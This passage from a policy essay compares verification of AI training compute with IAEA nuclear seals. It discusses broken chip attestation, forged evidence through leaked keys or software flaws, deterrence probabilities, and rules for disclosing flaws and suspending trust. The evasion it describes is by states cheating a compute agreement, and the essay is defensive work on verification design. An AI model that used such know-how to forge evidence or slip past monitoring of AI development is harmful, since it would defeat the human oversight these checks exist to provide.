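| Did the declared jobs run as described? | Saved records, old fingerprints and sample checks | Probably, for jobs with complete records |
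| Did the centre also carry out a forbidden run? | Old recorder data, power readings and interviews | No sign of one, but it remains possible |
| Is there a forbidden model somewhere else? | None from this building | Unknown |

The verifier could also calculate an upper limit on how much computation the centre had done. At 10^25 operations every 29 days, the centre could have performed at most about 1.9 × 10^26 in 18 months, so it could not have trained a model that needed more. If the power readings showed that the chips had been idle half the time, the limit would be half as high. Similarly, knowing how much plutonium was in a store before its seals failed limits how much anyone could have taken, although it does not show whether anyone took any.

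The verifier would lose much more if the recorders had shared the broken keys. The old fingerprints would then show only what the host state had chosen to report, and the verifier would depend on power readings and witnesses for the whole 18 months.

### Where the comparison with seals fails

The most obvious difference between seals and chips is the cost of replacing them. Replacing all the passive seals that the IAEA checked in 2021 would cost about $700,000, at $40 per seal. The accelerators in one data centre cost more than 400 times as much. A nuclear inspectorate can therefore afford to abandon a seal design when it learns that the design can be defeated, but an AI regime would be under strong pressure to keep using chips whose security had been broken.

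A seal's only purpose is to reveal tampering, so its designers can give up everything else for security. AI chips also have to do commercial work. Baker and colleagues point out that improving a chip's security features may delay or slow the whole chip, which its manufacturer has good reason to resist. This favours putting the verification equipment in separate devices that governments can replace without touching the chips.

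The most serious difference is that a verifier may be unable to check past computing once a chip's protections have failed. If a seal fails, inspectors can weigh the uranium again and get a result that doesn't depend on the seal. Computing leaves no such material behind. Used reactor fuel even carries a record of how the reactor has run, but a chip keeps no comparable record of the models it has trained. The verifier can check past work only if someone saved the data, and Harack and colleagues note that some training data may be too short-lived to keep. Theft is also harder to notice than with plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

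A regime based on chips can also lose its evidence much faster than the IAEA could lose the protection of its metal seals. Even with a technique that works on every seal, someone normally has to visit 1,000 containers to defeat 1,000 seals. A physical attack on chips has the same limit. But a software flaw, or the leak of a key that all the chips share, could let one person forge evidence from all 10,000 accelerators in an afternoon without entering the building.

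Chips have some advantages over seals. A manufacturer can fix many software flaws remotely, whereas nobody can improve a metal seal once it is on a door. The scale of AI training also gives inspectors more opportunities to notice cheating, although this advantage will shrink if developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for organising a response than for judging how much the verifier could recover. Inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium if they found it. A data centre is more like Iran's centrifuge workshops, where the equipment could have been producing something for years while nobody was watching.

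### Is breakable hardware worth using?

Ansari argues that breakable hardware can still be useful, even if it only makes cheating harder or leaves evidence of it. Most potential violators are not states with specialised laboratories, and even a modest obstacle may stop them.

Deterrence can work against states too. Cankaya uses a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who considered adversaries that will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

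p × C > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. With all three layers in the example, p is 0.94, and the cost of getting caught needs to be only slightly greater than the gain. With p at 0.80, it has to be 1.25 times the gain, and with p at 0.50, twice the gain. If the penalties are heavy enough, a regime can lose its best layer and still deter cheating.

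But deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the host state expects. If the host state discovers the weakness first, it knows that p has fallen to 0.80 or 0.50 while the verifier still believes it is 0.94. The verifier may then accept risks it would otherwise refuse, such as fewer inspections or a higher limit on training. Ansari supports imperfect hardware but warns that proposals which ignore adversaries could create a false sense of security and delay stronger measures. Johnston and Warner made the same complaint about seals when they wrote of "security theater".

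Cankaya would largely give up on building complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides would accept, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, the security features in AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair. But they think existing features might still be good enough, and that chips could eventually give more precise evidence than any outside device because the chips handle the data directly.

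The dispute is largely about whether chips would add to other checks or replace them. Suppose the verifier already has the power meters, with a detection chance of 0.5, and can afford one more measure. Attestation would raise the total to 0.85, while recorders with keys of their own would raise it to 0.80. Attestation looks slightly better, but a secret break would reduce its total to 0.50. If c is the probability that someone has secretly broken the chips, the expected chance of detection with attestation is

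0.85 − 0.35c

which falls below 0.80 once c exceeds about 14 percent. Researchers disclosed several cheap attacks on such hardware in 2025 and 2026, so against a state, 14 percent looks low. The recorders could have hidden flaws too, and a full comparison would allow for that, but they are simpler and the verifier can choose who makes them.

If the verifier already has both recorders and meters, adding chip attestation raises the total from 0.80 to 0.94, and breaking the chips only returns it to 0.80. Breakable chips are therefore worth using as an extra layer. They become dangerous when a government cites them as a reason to drop inspections or recorders. A sensible rule would be to decide how much other checking the agreement needs as if the chips provided no evidence.

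### Rules to agree before a break

After a trusted chip's security is broken, the host state will want to avoid a costly pause, and the verifier may suspect the host of cheating. They would find it much easier to agree on a procedure beforehand, when neither knows whose data centre will be in doubt.

An AI verification regime should first require independent testing of its chips. Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. In 2025 Nvidia had no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies that had one seldom offered more than $100,000 even for the most serious flaws, which is very little compared with $300 million worth of chips in a single data centre. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects first, then attacks by the best teams available, possibly including intelligence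 agencies, and only then mass production. The IAEA likewise learned from seals that a negative assessment of a finished design can waste years of work. Testing should continue after approval, because a design that resists attack today may not do so in five years.

The agreement also needs a rule for reporting flaws. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer in confidence and give it time to prepare a fix. In the seven months between the private and public disclosure of Battering RAM, the data centre in the example could have completed seven forbidden runs. Telling only the manufacturer could also favour one side, because the manufacturer is probably based in one of the rival states or an ally of one. But if researchers publish the full method at once, anyone can use it before a defence exists.

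One compromise would be to tell both governments within days that a component is under suspicion, but to share the method of attack only with a small joint laboratory. Johnston's team handled its attacks on seals in much this way, publishing statistics and discussing the details privately. The warning would tip off a dishonest host state, but it would also let the verifier send inspectors and save records. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar balance for verification methods in general, with outside experts examining some details while others stay secret.

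No reporting rule can force an intelligence agency to reveal a flaw it found itself. Harack and colleagues describe how governments often keep quiet about violations because disclosure might expose their sources. Governments could hide a flaw for the same reason, or because they want to exploit it. The verifier therefore has to plan for weaknesses that nobody will report, which is another reason to keep checks that do not depend on the chips.

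Somebody must also have the authority to declare a component unreliable. The manufacturer is a poor choice, since Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats they say their products protect against. The host state would be tempted to deny the problem, and the verifier might exaggerate it to force a rival's data centre to close. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions of experts that helped to settle doubts about compliance in nuclear arms control. Such a commission could ask a neutral laboratory to repeat the attack. If the attack worked again, that would settle the question without anyone accusing the host state.

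The agreement should make it easy to stop relying on a component and much harder to accuse a government of cheating. It could let either side suspend the use of attestations as evidence, which would trigger the count, the preservation of records and the extra guards. For findings that remain unclear, Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. Cankaya adds that the two sides need to learn in advance how often the system fails innocently, because treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Both sides should limit the number of unexplained failures allowed on either side, since the verifier's machines could also leak secrets through deliberate failures.

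The two governments should also decide in advance how long to keep records and who pays for a shutdown. If inspectors closed the data centre for a month and found nothing, the host state would lose about $14 million because of a flaw it did not create. Sharing that cost would give it less reason to dispute the next report of a flaw.
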